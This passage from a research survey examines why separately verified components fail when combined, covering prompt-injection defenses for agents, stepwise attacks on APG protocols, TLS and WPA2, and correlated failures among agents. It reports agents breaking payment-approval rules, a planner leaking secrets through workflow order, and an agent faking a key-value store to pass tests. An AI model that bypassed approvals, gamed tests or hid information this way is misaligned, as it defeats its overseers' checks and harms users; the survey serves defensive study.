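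ChainCaps also doesn't enforce noninterference. If a newsletter normally goes out every Friday and ChainCaps blocks it one week, subscribers may guess that something confidential got into it. Jiang and colleagues exclude such hidden channels from their guarantee.

### Blocking or repairing a combination

*Unsafe Only in Combination* introduces CAPSPLIT-IB, a system that looks directly for dangerous combinations. An example is an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data outside. Each is useful alone, but together they let an attacker use the message to send private data to an outsider. Like Spera, the researchers represent each combination as a hyperedge, but they also give it a weight. When a tool call would complete an unsafe combination, CAPSPLIT-IB chooses the smallest change that makes the call safe, so it doesn't always have to block the call.

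The researchers also built CCL-Bench, which turns existing security tests into matched variants to measure how much of the risk comes from combining the ingredients. The risk is superadditive if it exceeds the sum of the ingredients' separate risks, and testing one ingredient at a time would miss the excess.

Across three sets of tasks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a part of AgentDyn held back for testing, CAPSPLIT-IB reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%. It also preserved more of the agents' usefulness on tasks that depend on context than defenses that track data flows did. But the 1.18% is a measured rate rather than a guaranteed limit. Because CAPSPLIT-IB changes tool calls, other checks have to examine the changed call, as with Besanson's corrected prices.

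## What went wrong when verified components were used together?

In most documented cases, the verified components behaved as proved, and the failures came from something the proofs did not cover. The cause was sometimes another component that used the same keys, sometimes a false assumption about the network or disk, and sometimes a specification that described the wrong behaviour. Verified AI agents are too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence comes from security protocols, replicated databases and cryptographic libraries.

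### Two safe protocols that share a key

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two computers, for example, confirm each other's identity. Researchers usually verify a protocol as if no other protocol used the network. In *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks*, Cremers (2006) dropped that assumption for 30 published protocols and found that 23 could be attacked with messages from another protocol that used the same keys. In *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols*, Blot, Dreier and Lafourcade modelled protocols from that work in a different verification tool and got the same results.

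Many of those protocols also have flaws when they run alone, so the figure of 23 doesn't measure how often two sound protocols clash. Blot and colleagues also tested eight pairs from another study and found that seven lost at least one property that both protocols have alone.

One such pair is APG.3 and APG.2. Each lets computers A and B authenticate each other with the help of a server, and A shares a secret key K with that server. Write {…}K for a message encrypted with K. Under APG.3, A sends out a fresh random number N₁ and then waits for {N₁, N₂, B}K, which it takes as the server's confirmation that B is there and chose N₂. Under APG.2, A creates a message of exactly this form itself whenever B contacts it. An attacker can use this as follows:

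1. A starts APG.3 and sends N₁ to B. The attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker pretends to be B, starts APG.2 with A, and sends N₁ as B's random number.
3. A follows APG.2, picks a new number N₂, and sends out {N₁, N₂, B}K for the server.
4. The attacker returns this message to A as the server's reply in APG.3. A now believes that it has authenticated B, which never took part.

The attacker never learns K. APG.3 is safe on its own because an attacker can't get the confirmation without the server's help, but APG.2 lets the attacker get it without that help. This is what Owicki and Gries called interference, except that it happens through messages instead of shared variables.

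*Trust a Few* (2026) describes a result by Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner that an attacker can break any security protocol by designing a second one that shares its keys. Applications that aren't security protocols can also create this problem. Canetti, Meadows and Syverson demonstrate attacks on widely used protocols that are impossible when only the protocol runs, however many times, but become possible when some applications use its keys.

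### Three handshakes in TLS

TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, had this kind of flaw in how its own parts worked together. In a full handshake, a browser and a server agree on a secret. Resumption lets them reconnect quickly with the same secret. Renegotiation starts a new handshake inside an existing connection, for instance because the server now requires the user to log in with a certificate.

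After researchers found an attack on renegotiation in 2009, engineers added a safeguard. Each renegotiation includes a checksum of the previous handshake on that connection, so an attacker can't splice two connections together. Giesen, Kohlar and Stebila proved in 2013 that this safeguard makes renegotiation secure in their model, which didn't include resumption. A year later Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues published the triple-handshake attack in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*:

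1. The user connects to the attacker's website, and the attacker connects to the user's bank. The attacker arranges for both connections to have the same secret. The checksums still differ, because the two servers have different certificates.
2. Both connections break off and resume. A resumption doesn't repeat the certificates, so the attacker can pass every message along unchanged, and now the checksums match too.
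3. The attacker sends the bank a request, and the bank asks for renegotiation with a certificate. The attacker relays the user's answer. The safeguard compares checksums, finds that they match and lets the login through, and the bank may treat the attacker's earlier request as the user's.

The 2013 proof is still correct for TLS without resumption. The failure came from an interaction between resumption and the safeguard, which relied on different connections having different checksums. Resumption could make those checksums equal. The repair mixes a digest of the full handshake, including certificates, into the secret, so the two connections no longer share the same secret. Few people were at risk, because the attack needs a user who logs in with a certificate and a browser that accepts a change of server mid-connection.

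### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks at the time, had separate proofs for its handshake and its encryption method. Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proved in 2005 that the four-message handshake keeps the session key secret and authenticates both sides. The proof for the encryption method assumes that a device never uses the same packet number twice with one key.

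This assumption is essential. The device combines each message m with a stream of bits k that depends only on the key and the packet number. If two messages use the same stream, anyone who captures both encrypted packets can compute

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂,

where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying. The stream cancels out, so whoever knows or guesses one message can read the other.

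In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to make devices repeat their packet numbers. A device installs the key and starts numbering its packets when it receives the third handshake message. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and restarted the numbering, so an attacker only had to hold back the fourth message.

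Both properties proved in 2005 still held during the attack. The key stayed secret, and each side was who it claimed to be. The proof did not cover when or how often a device installs the key. I would classify this as a false assumption, though one could also call it an interaction between the handshake and the encryption. The assumption was stated precisely in the encryption proof, but nobody had proved that the handshake satisfied it. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) later modelled the handshake and the encryption together and showed that the repaired standard is secure in that model.

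An agent could repeat this mistake with its spending cap. If a payments workflow times out and restarts, and its setup step resets sA to zero, the spending check still works correctly but no longer keeps total spending within the budget.

### Bugs around a verified core

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for such gaps in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. The team read the code and specifications, and checked whether a bug found in one system also occurred in the others. They also ran the servers while simulating duplicated and reordered network packets, incomplete disk writes and spurious system errors.

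They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A crash while the server replaces its saved data destroys the old copy before the new one is safe |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program tests the wrong variable, so it always passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashes, the build tool reports that the program is correct, whatever it does |
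| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the bugs in Chapar let users see wrong data even though its proof held. Chapar is designed to ensure that anyone who sees an effect also sees its cause. Its proof assumes a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may deliver a packet twice. In the team's test, one client wrote "NA" to a record and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read the request and wrote "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered the "NA" packet again, and a server reapplied it. A third client could now see the reply but found "NA" where the request should have been. Chapar's developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties in their model, and they suggested ways to provide those properties.

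Verdi had a command injection bug, a kind of problem familiar to people who work with AI agents. Its clients sent commands as text separated by line breaks, and the code didn't distinguish these from line breaks inside the data. A client could therefore hide a second command in a record's name, and the server would carry out both.

The proofs did make a large difference. Fonseca and colleagues went through a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports, at least one in each system. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after a deliberate eight-month search is still impressive. The researchers attribute this to redundancy. A verified part violates its intended property only if a programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification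 or the verifier, hides the first, whereas one mistake is enough to cause a bug in the connecting layer.

A proof's coverage can end partway through a file, not only where two files meet. One crash in Verdi happened inside code that a tool had generated from the verified source. The proof didn't cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory for its nested function calls when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

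IronFleet, the system with the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting layer. But its specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the property they were proving differently, but it would be a serious bug in an agent that pays invoices.

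### A dispute about verified cryptography

The verification boundary is the line between what has been proved and what people trust without proof. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines this boundary in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, and reports 13 vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a 32-bit message counter that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library uses the same number twice with one key, much as WPA2 devices did.

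Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. In Bhargavan's experience over a decade, bugs keep turning up in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, while "large verified components have remained bug-free". Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. An older library, HACL*, has 245,000 lines of verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code in C. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found errors in the connecting code.

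Kobeissi's company answered with three examples, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). Two are wrong specifications for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM multiplies a number x by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round this way, one adds half the divisor first:

⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

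The specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The constant 1664 is correct for a neighbouring function, which divides by 3329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 where the standard gives 0. The program used the correct formula, so checking it against the specification should have failed and exposed the mismatch. But the build settings made the verifier accept that part without checking it. The third example is a false lemma that numbers up to 4,095 fit into a single bit. The verifier had never checked this lemma either, although the project's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

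Bhargavan's post predates these findings. In all three, the program was right and the specification or lemma was wrong, so they don't refute the claim about running code. But they do undermine the reason for trusting it, since a proof that no machine has checked offers no more assurance than a comment. Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification again before it goes in, but Symbolic Software found no automated process in the repository that checked the slow modules, where the false lemma was. Kobeissi is a party to the dispute, but anyone can check the arithmetic. In a security advisory published the same day as the reply, Cryspen also credited Kobeissi with reporting two of the faults it fixed (Cryspen, 2026).

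Kobeissi's fourth finding in specification and proof code is that the proofs for one type of processor took a false statement about multiplication as an axiom, and a false axiom may make it possible to prove anything.

AI is now making it possible to extend the boundary of what is verified much further. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google proved key security properties of Signal's own protocol library, from the protocol down to its unmodified machine code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a small trusted checker had to accept every proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, where an error could go undetected. But an unverified wrapper is much less likely to go unnoticed when the proof covers the machine code.

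### Rules under which protocols do combine

Researchers responded to attacks like the one on APG.3 by looking for conditions under which separately verified protocols are safe together. *Trust a Few* summarises a theorem by Guttman and Thayer about disjoint encryption, the condition that neither protocol creates or opens the other's encrypted messages. Under this condition, any run of the combination can be turned into a run of the first protocol alone, so the first protocol keeps its security goals.

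The obvious way to meet this condition is to use separate keys. An easier way is tagging, which Cremers also sketches as a remedy. Each protocol puts its own name inside every message before encrypting it. In the attack above, A's message would then be {"APG.2", N₁, N₂, B}K, and A would refuse it as a reply in APG.3. The attacker can't change the tag without knowing K. *Composing security protocols* (2014) proves results of this kind for privacy as well as secrecy, and its theorems allow protocols to share standard cryptographic operations if they tag them differently. The theorems cover only the tagged versions, so the owners of an existing protocol may have to change it.

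These theorems concern messages, but an agent's workflows also share databases. *Stateful Protocol Composition* (Hess, Mödersheim and Brucker, 2018) extends the approach to protocols that share databases. For example, one protocol may register public keys, another certify them and a third revoke them, all using the same database. Assumptions and guarantees, as in Jones's method, govern how each protocol may use the database. Designers can check the conditions from the protocols' texts, without exploring the states the system can reach.

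Hess and colleagues start their proof with a hypothetical attack on the combination, which they describe as a list of constraints on which messages the attacker must be able to construct and what the database must contain at each step. They then keep only the constraints that belong to one protocol and show that these can still be satisfied. An attack on the combination would therefore give an attack on a single protocol, which the separate proofs have ruled out. They checked the hardest part of this argument in the proof assistant Isabelle.

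Their theorem also needs the attacker to be unable to pass off one kind of data as another. A sufficient condition is that for any two message parts t and t′ that aren't just blanks,

(∃δ: δ(t) = δ(t′)) ⇒ Γ(t) = Γ(t′),

where δ fills in the blanks and Γ gives the type. In words, parts that could ever look the same must have the same type. One of the pairs that Blot and colleagues tested violates this, because an attacker can present a session key and a timestamp together as if they were one random number. APG.3 and APG.2 need tags as well, since the attack on them uses only data of the right types.

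Universal composability, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001, asks more of each protocol and promises more in return. One first describes an ideal service F, such as a trusted courier who delivers messages unread. A protocol π realises F if, for every attacker 𝒜 on π, there is an attacker 𝒮 on F such that no environment Z can tell the two apart:

EXEC(π, 𝒜, Z) ≈ EXEC(F, 𝒮, Z).

The environment represents everything else that is running, including other protocols. It sets the inputs and receives the outputs. Because the real protocol π looks like the ideal service F in every environment, engineers can design a large system around F and then substitute π, and the system stays secure.

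The basic theorem assumes that π shares no secret state with other protocols or with other runs of itself. Protocols that share one long-term key need an extension, which Canetti and Rabin supplied in 2003. Some useful tasks can't meet this very strong notion of security without a trusted party or some trusted setup.

### Isolation in a helicopter

Another approach is to keep components from reaching each other. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central program of an operating system, which runs other programs in separate compartments. Its developers proved that its roughly 7,500 lines of C code behave as specified, and later that a program can affect another compartment only where its access rights allow. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, put the effort at 31.2 person-years.

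DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its HACMS programme. Engineers rebuilt the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter on seL4, divided its software into compartments, and allowed only the connections that the design required. In an early exercise, professional attackers who already controlled the camera's software couldn't break into the rest of the computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes a flight in February 2017 during which malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks took over some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

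Much of the helicopter's software had no proof. Flight control was safe because it didn't rely on the camera software behaving well, and a verified kernel kept the two apart. The APG protocols relied on others staying within a limit, but nothing enforced it. In WPA2, nobody had checked that the handshake kept to the limit the encryption needed.

A proof is stronger evidence than a failed attack, but it also has limits. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that people often read "proved secure" as "secure against everything". But a proof covers only a model, and models of programs normally assume, for example, that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The Rowhammer attack violates this assumption by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Murray and van Oorschot also warn that an owner may have to restrict how a system is used to keep the assumptions true,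 which makes the guarantee brittle. Such restrictions are easier to maintain for a helicopter's mission computer than for an office agent that gets new tools every month.

### What agent workflows can borrow

Tagging also works well for records that ordinary program code checks. Suppose a manager approves a refund, and the approval contains only "Smith & Co., 45, approved". If the payments workflow accepts approvals in the same format, the agent could use this one to pay an unrelated invoice from Smith & Co., even if each workflow has a correct proof that it never spends without an approval. The remedy is the same as for APG.3. The approval should name the workflow and the particular request, the approval service should sign it, and the payment tool should reject anything else.

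A tag gives much less protection if only a language model reads it. The protocol theorems assume that honest participants follow their instructions exactly, but a language model may act on a message with the wrong tag, or accept a false tag that an attacker typed into an email. One could instead treat the model as the attacker. Protocol researchers already assume that the attacker controls the network and can read, withhold and recombine every message, but can't break encryption or forge signatures. If the tools sign and tag the messages they send each other, and meet the other conditions of a composition theorem, their guarantees hold whatever the model does with those messages in between. This wouldn't protect a secret that the model can read, because under the theorem anything the attacker can read is no longer secret.

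A company can also isolate an agent's workflows by running each one's tools in a separate process, with separate passwords and files. But if one model handles both workflows in one context, data can pass between them through that context, which the kernel doesn't control. Isolation doesn't protect the joint budget either, because a kernel lets any program with permission to spend keep spending.

The findings about verification boundaries probably apply most directly to agents. Fonseca and colleagues found 11 of their 16 bugs in one layer, and an agent's counterpart to that layer is the code that connects the verified rules to banks, mail servers and databases. A company can test that code for the same faults, such as a payment request that arrives twice, a reply that breaks off halfway, or a crash between checking and recording. The test kit that the researchers built after the study detects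 13 of the 16 bugs.

They also tested specifications by deliberately damaging the program. Their tool makes small random changes, such as deleting a statement, and looks for damaged versions that still pass verification. It rediscovered the IronFleet omission after an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function. A company could test a whole agent the same way by removing the budget check from the refunds workflow and verifying everything again. If every proof still succeeds, none of them guaranteed that the agent would stay within budget.

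## How do guarantees combine when compliance is only probable?

If every workflow has to comply, the overall failure rate is at most the sum of the individual failure rates. Suppose an agent runs 20 workflows a day, and each breaks its rule on 1% of days. Then the agent breaks some rule on at most 20% of days, however the failures are related. This limit holds only if each rate was measured with all 20 workflows running, and it is useless once the sum reaches 100%.

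Companies have to work with compliance rates because code can't check every rule. A runtime check can block every refund above a limit, and any number of such checks can be enforced at once, but no simple check can decide whether a summary is accurate. Even where code could enforce a rule, often nobody has written the check. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) had four models do simulated banking work and audited nine tasks in which payments needed approval. Gemini 4 Argon broke the approval rule in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it made a payment, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67.

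Even a clean record of 67 attempts is weak evidence. If the attempts are independent, an agent that breaks the rule 4% of the time would still complete all 67 without a violation about one time in 15. To keep the sum of the failure rates for 20 workflows to 1%, each workflow can fail in at most 0.05% of runs. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 runs of each workflow without a failure.

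### Adding and multiplying

Let pᵢ be the probability that workflow i complies. If the workflows fail independently, the probability that all n comply is the product p₁ × … × pₙ. Without any assumption about how the failures are related, we know only that

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all comply) ≤ min pᵢ.

The lower limit is the rule about adding failure rates, written in terms of compliance. The upper limit holds because the workflows can't all comply more often than the least reliable one does.

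| Workflows | Independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that each comply with probability 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 4 that each comply with probability 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.75 |

Assuming that workflows fail independently raises the combined guarantee by only two percentage points when failures are rare, but by much more when they are common. The probability that all four workflows comply reaches the floor of 0 if exactly one of them fails in every run, with the failing workflow varying from run to run.

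When two workflows compete for the same resource, multiplying their success rates can overstate how often both succeed. With the joint cap of 100 enforced, a payment of 60 and a refund of 45 can't both go through on the same day. If each goes first on half the days, each succeeds on half the days. Multiplying these rates gives a quarter of days on which both succeed, when in fact there are none.

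### When two agents fail together

More often, components fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* with two agents, the first of which handed its work to the second. The agents carried out 18,000 short retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and code scored each agent's compliance. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model in a third of the tasks, a smaller model from the same company in another third, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest. The team fixed its hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the results.

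| Second agent | Both comply: if independent | Both comply: measured | Both fail: if independent | Both fail: measured | Both failed, of tasks where either failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 38% | 60% | 15% | 36% | 90.0% |
| Other model, same company | 30% | 48% | 20% | 38% | 73.6% |
| Other model, other company | 39% | 58% | 14% | 33% | 79.4% |

Multiplication is wrong in both pairs of columns, but with opposite consequences. For two agents,

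P(both comply) = p₁p₂ + c, and P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c,

where c is the covariance, which is positive if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks. In a chain where both must comply, a positive c makes the product too pessimistic, so the error is on the safe side. If the second agent is a safeguard, harm occurs when both fail, and the product makes the safeguard look better than it is. Bhardwaj and colleagues sometimes call the multiplied figure unsafe without saying which case they mean, but by their own proofs it's unsafe only for safeguards.

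Suppose a payments workflow misses 10% of fake invoices and a review workflow also misses 10%. If their failures were independent, 1% of fake invoices would get past both. If their failures overlapped by 90%, as in the first row of the table, about 9.5% would get past both, and the review would catch almost none of the fake invoices that the payments workflow missed.

Changing the second agent's model made its failures less closely related to the first agent's. The odds ratio, which can compare pairs of agents that fail at different rates, divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has not. It was about 784 when both agents used the same model, 131 when the second used the other model from the same company, and 107 when it used Google's. The drop from 784 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 131 and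 107 could be, so changing the company as well had no clear effect. The smaller Mistral model failed alone on 757 tasks, which lowered the overlap without making its failures less related to the first agent's. This is why the last column of the table seems to show that changing the company made things worse.

Testing one replacement model of each kind isn't enough to show whether the company matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, with other features held equal. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies, so switching models may help less as models improve.

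When two agents work in sequence, some of the overlap in their failures may arise because bad work from the first makes the second fail. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found strong overlap between agents that worked in parallel and never saw each other's output. The agents were mid-sized open models that failed on more than a third of tasks, so the 90% figure probably doesn't carry over to the best current models. In a smaller test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the two agents failed on 1.7% and 5.9% of 1,901 tasks. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail on about two tasks, but both failed on 33.

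*Bank-World* shows a similar pattern when one current model repeats a task. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 25 single-turn tasks eight times each and fully completed 42% of its attempts. It completed six of the tasks all eight times and never completed eight others. If every attempt had an independent 42% chance of success, it would complete about 0.1% of tasks all eight times and 99% at least once. Some tasks are too hard for it, so trying again helps much less than it would under that assumption.

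### Second opinions and votes

Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the versions tend to fail together because they all follow one specification, and programmers with similar training misread its ambiguous parts in the same way. Using different language models doesn't remove this cause, since two models may also misread an unclear refund policy in the same way.

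*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures how much improvement is lost when programs don't fail independently, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would give, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30%.

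*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) had three models read official web pages about nine chemicals, ten times each, and kept every hazard statement that a majority reported. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors that single models made. The remaining error came after a failed connection left only two models. But the best model, GPT-5-mini, made no errors by itself, so voting mainly protects a company that doesn't know which model is best. No two models failed in the same run, but with only nine chemicals this is weak evidence that their failures are unrelated.

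The program that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and the probability that too many models fail is f, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v)f. Adding models can lower f, but it can't bring the total below v.

Agents can also become statistically dependent through a shared input. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services, and each agent's prompt contained a random number. Groups completed less work when all their members had the same number than when the numbers differed. Taken over all groups, the two kinds of group received the same prompts and chose each service nearly equally often, so measuring each agent separately would have revealed no difference. An agent's workflows often share a memory, so a wrong note there could make several of them fail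 at once.

### A floor from measured joint behaviour

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring how often components comply together, then calculating the lowest overall compliance rate that fits the measurements. Suppose three workflows each comply in 60% of runs. Given only those rates, it is possible that all three never comply in the same run. But if each pair complies together in 46.5% of runs, then the first workflow complies while the second fails in 60 − 46.5 = 13.5% of runs, and it complies while the third fails in 13.5% as well. All three therefore comply in at least 60 − 13.5 − 13.5 = 33% of runs.

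A linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints, does this for more workflows. With n workflows there are 2ⁿ patterns of who complies and who fails. Let x(c) be the unknown probability of pattern c. The program minimises x(all comply), subject to

- x(c) ≥ 0 for every pattern, and all the x(c) adding up to 1;
- for each measured group S, the x(c) of all patterns in which everyone in S complies adding up to the measured rate for S.

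Because measured rates are uncertain, the actual certificate uses a confidence interval for each rate and divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the intervals. If every interval contains its true rate, the true probabilities satisfy all the constraints, so the minimum can't exceed the true overall rate. This method requires independent runs but not independent workflows.

The team applied this to 717 tasks that four agents running the same model had each carried out. The rates for single agents and pairs gave a floor of 0.2455. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 0.4116. All four agents complied on 53% of the tasks, and counting those tasks directly gives a floor of about 0.50. The linear program is therefore useful mainly when a company has tested its workflows in small groups but never all together.

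Twenty workflows have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to measure, and more than a million possible combinations in total. The certificate also applies only to the task mix, model versions and arrangement that the company tested, so a model upgrade requires new measurements.

A common shortcut is to fit a standard statistical model of dependence to the data on pairs. In the example with three workflows, one such model gives 39%, although the true rate can be 33% with the same rates for single workflows and pairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated that case and used the model to calculate a lower bound that should have been valid 95% of the time. It was valid in 36% of trials with 250 runs each and in 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data moved the bound closer to the model's wrong estimate. The linear program's floor was valid in every trial.

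### Rates that change in a group

Rates from separate tests can also be wrong for the combined system, and then neither adding nor multiplying them gives a valid result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers that all ran the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

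The teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points fewer with Opus 4.7, and about 1 point fewer with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

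The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one module, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the single agents' average advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence but not proof, because a language model identified the behaviours from transcripts and the link was weaker for the recommender.

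Having agents review each module didn't reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer agent responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any module.

One agent with many workflows may have the same problem if each workflow has its own context and instructions, because then no workflow is assigned to check the combined result. If one context covers all the work, the agent is more like the single agents in the study. Srinivasan and colleagues tested neither arrangement. Their teams split one task, and none of the parts had a separate proof or a measured compliance rate.

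*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that share a resource but work for different people. In 77 scenarios, it compares one coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can exchange messages. The table shows the results for two of the five models tested.

| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
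|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a release deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients share a clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or made a group booking, and the coordinator respected one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs the agent acted before the message reached its context. The same problem, a stale read, caused the overspending in payments and refunds. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with and without a check that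 blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the request was respected in 73% of reruns with the check and 46% of those without it.

These results support letting one agent see all the requests that draw on a shared resource. They don't show how often such an agent would break a formal rule, because the study measured how well the users were served. Separate agents also don't necessarily do worse. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator, which didn't receive those instructions.

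## What changes when a capable planner chooses how to combine the workflows?

A proof that covers every sequence of actions an agent can take holds no matter how well the agent plans. But better planning can increase the risk from anything the proof leaves out. In a conventional program, a programmer decides the order in which components run, so engineers can read and test the sequence in advance. An AI agent chooses the order of its workflows as it runs, carries notes from one to the next in its memory, and may create a workflow that nobody has tested.

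### The argument from planning

The argument has four steps:

1. A proof about every possible sequence of actions holds for any planner.
2. The proof covers only the effects that its models describe.
3. A planner that pursues a goal may find combinations with unmodelled effects that chance would seldom produce.
4. Gaps between the models therefore matter more as planning improves.

Let T be the set of traces that the agent's tools and runtime checks permit, and let Φ be the set of acceptable traces. The planner can only select traces from T, so if T ⊆ Φ, everything it does is acceptable. For example, a payment tool that checks the total across all workflows and spends in one indivisible step keeps spending within the cap for any order of workflows, including new ones that the agent invents. The guarantee fails if the agent can write a script that reaches the bank another way, because T then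 contains traces that the proof didn't cover.

Confidentiality is the exception, because it depends on which other traces are possible. Suppose an agent has read about a merger and then runs ten routine workflows whose order outsiders can see. All 3,628,800 orders are permitted and none looks suspicious, but the planner can convey almost 22 bits by choosing one, enough to encode any six-digit number. Fixed code that always ran the workflows in the same order would reveal nothing through that order.

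People agree on the second step but disagree about how much a model has to describe. In an online discussion of the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter argued that a model that could tell harmful code from safe code would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI itself. Another replied that the model has to predict only the variables that matter for the safety specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake without modelling the climate. The first commenter answered that those variables can depend on almost anything else. This objection is weak for recorded spending, which depends on a few payment tools, but strong for a rule against misleading customers, because whether customers are misled depends on what they read and believe.

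Suppose an agent has ten workflows, and exactly one sequence of four different workflows does harm. There are 5,040 possible sequences, so 1,000 random test runs would miss the harmful one about 82% of the time. But a planner that compares all the sequences will choose the harmful one every time if it scores best on the planner's goal. Most harmful sequences wouldn't score best, but sometimes a harmful sequence is also a shortcut to the goal.

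*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under names and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it never stored the data. The test data was predictable, so the program regenerated it on request. Random changes to the code would almost never produce this shortcut. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a broader class of cases, in which agents get around a task through glitches, omissions or unintended interactions in the task's environment.

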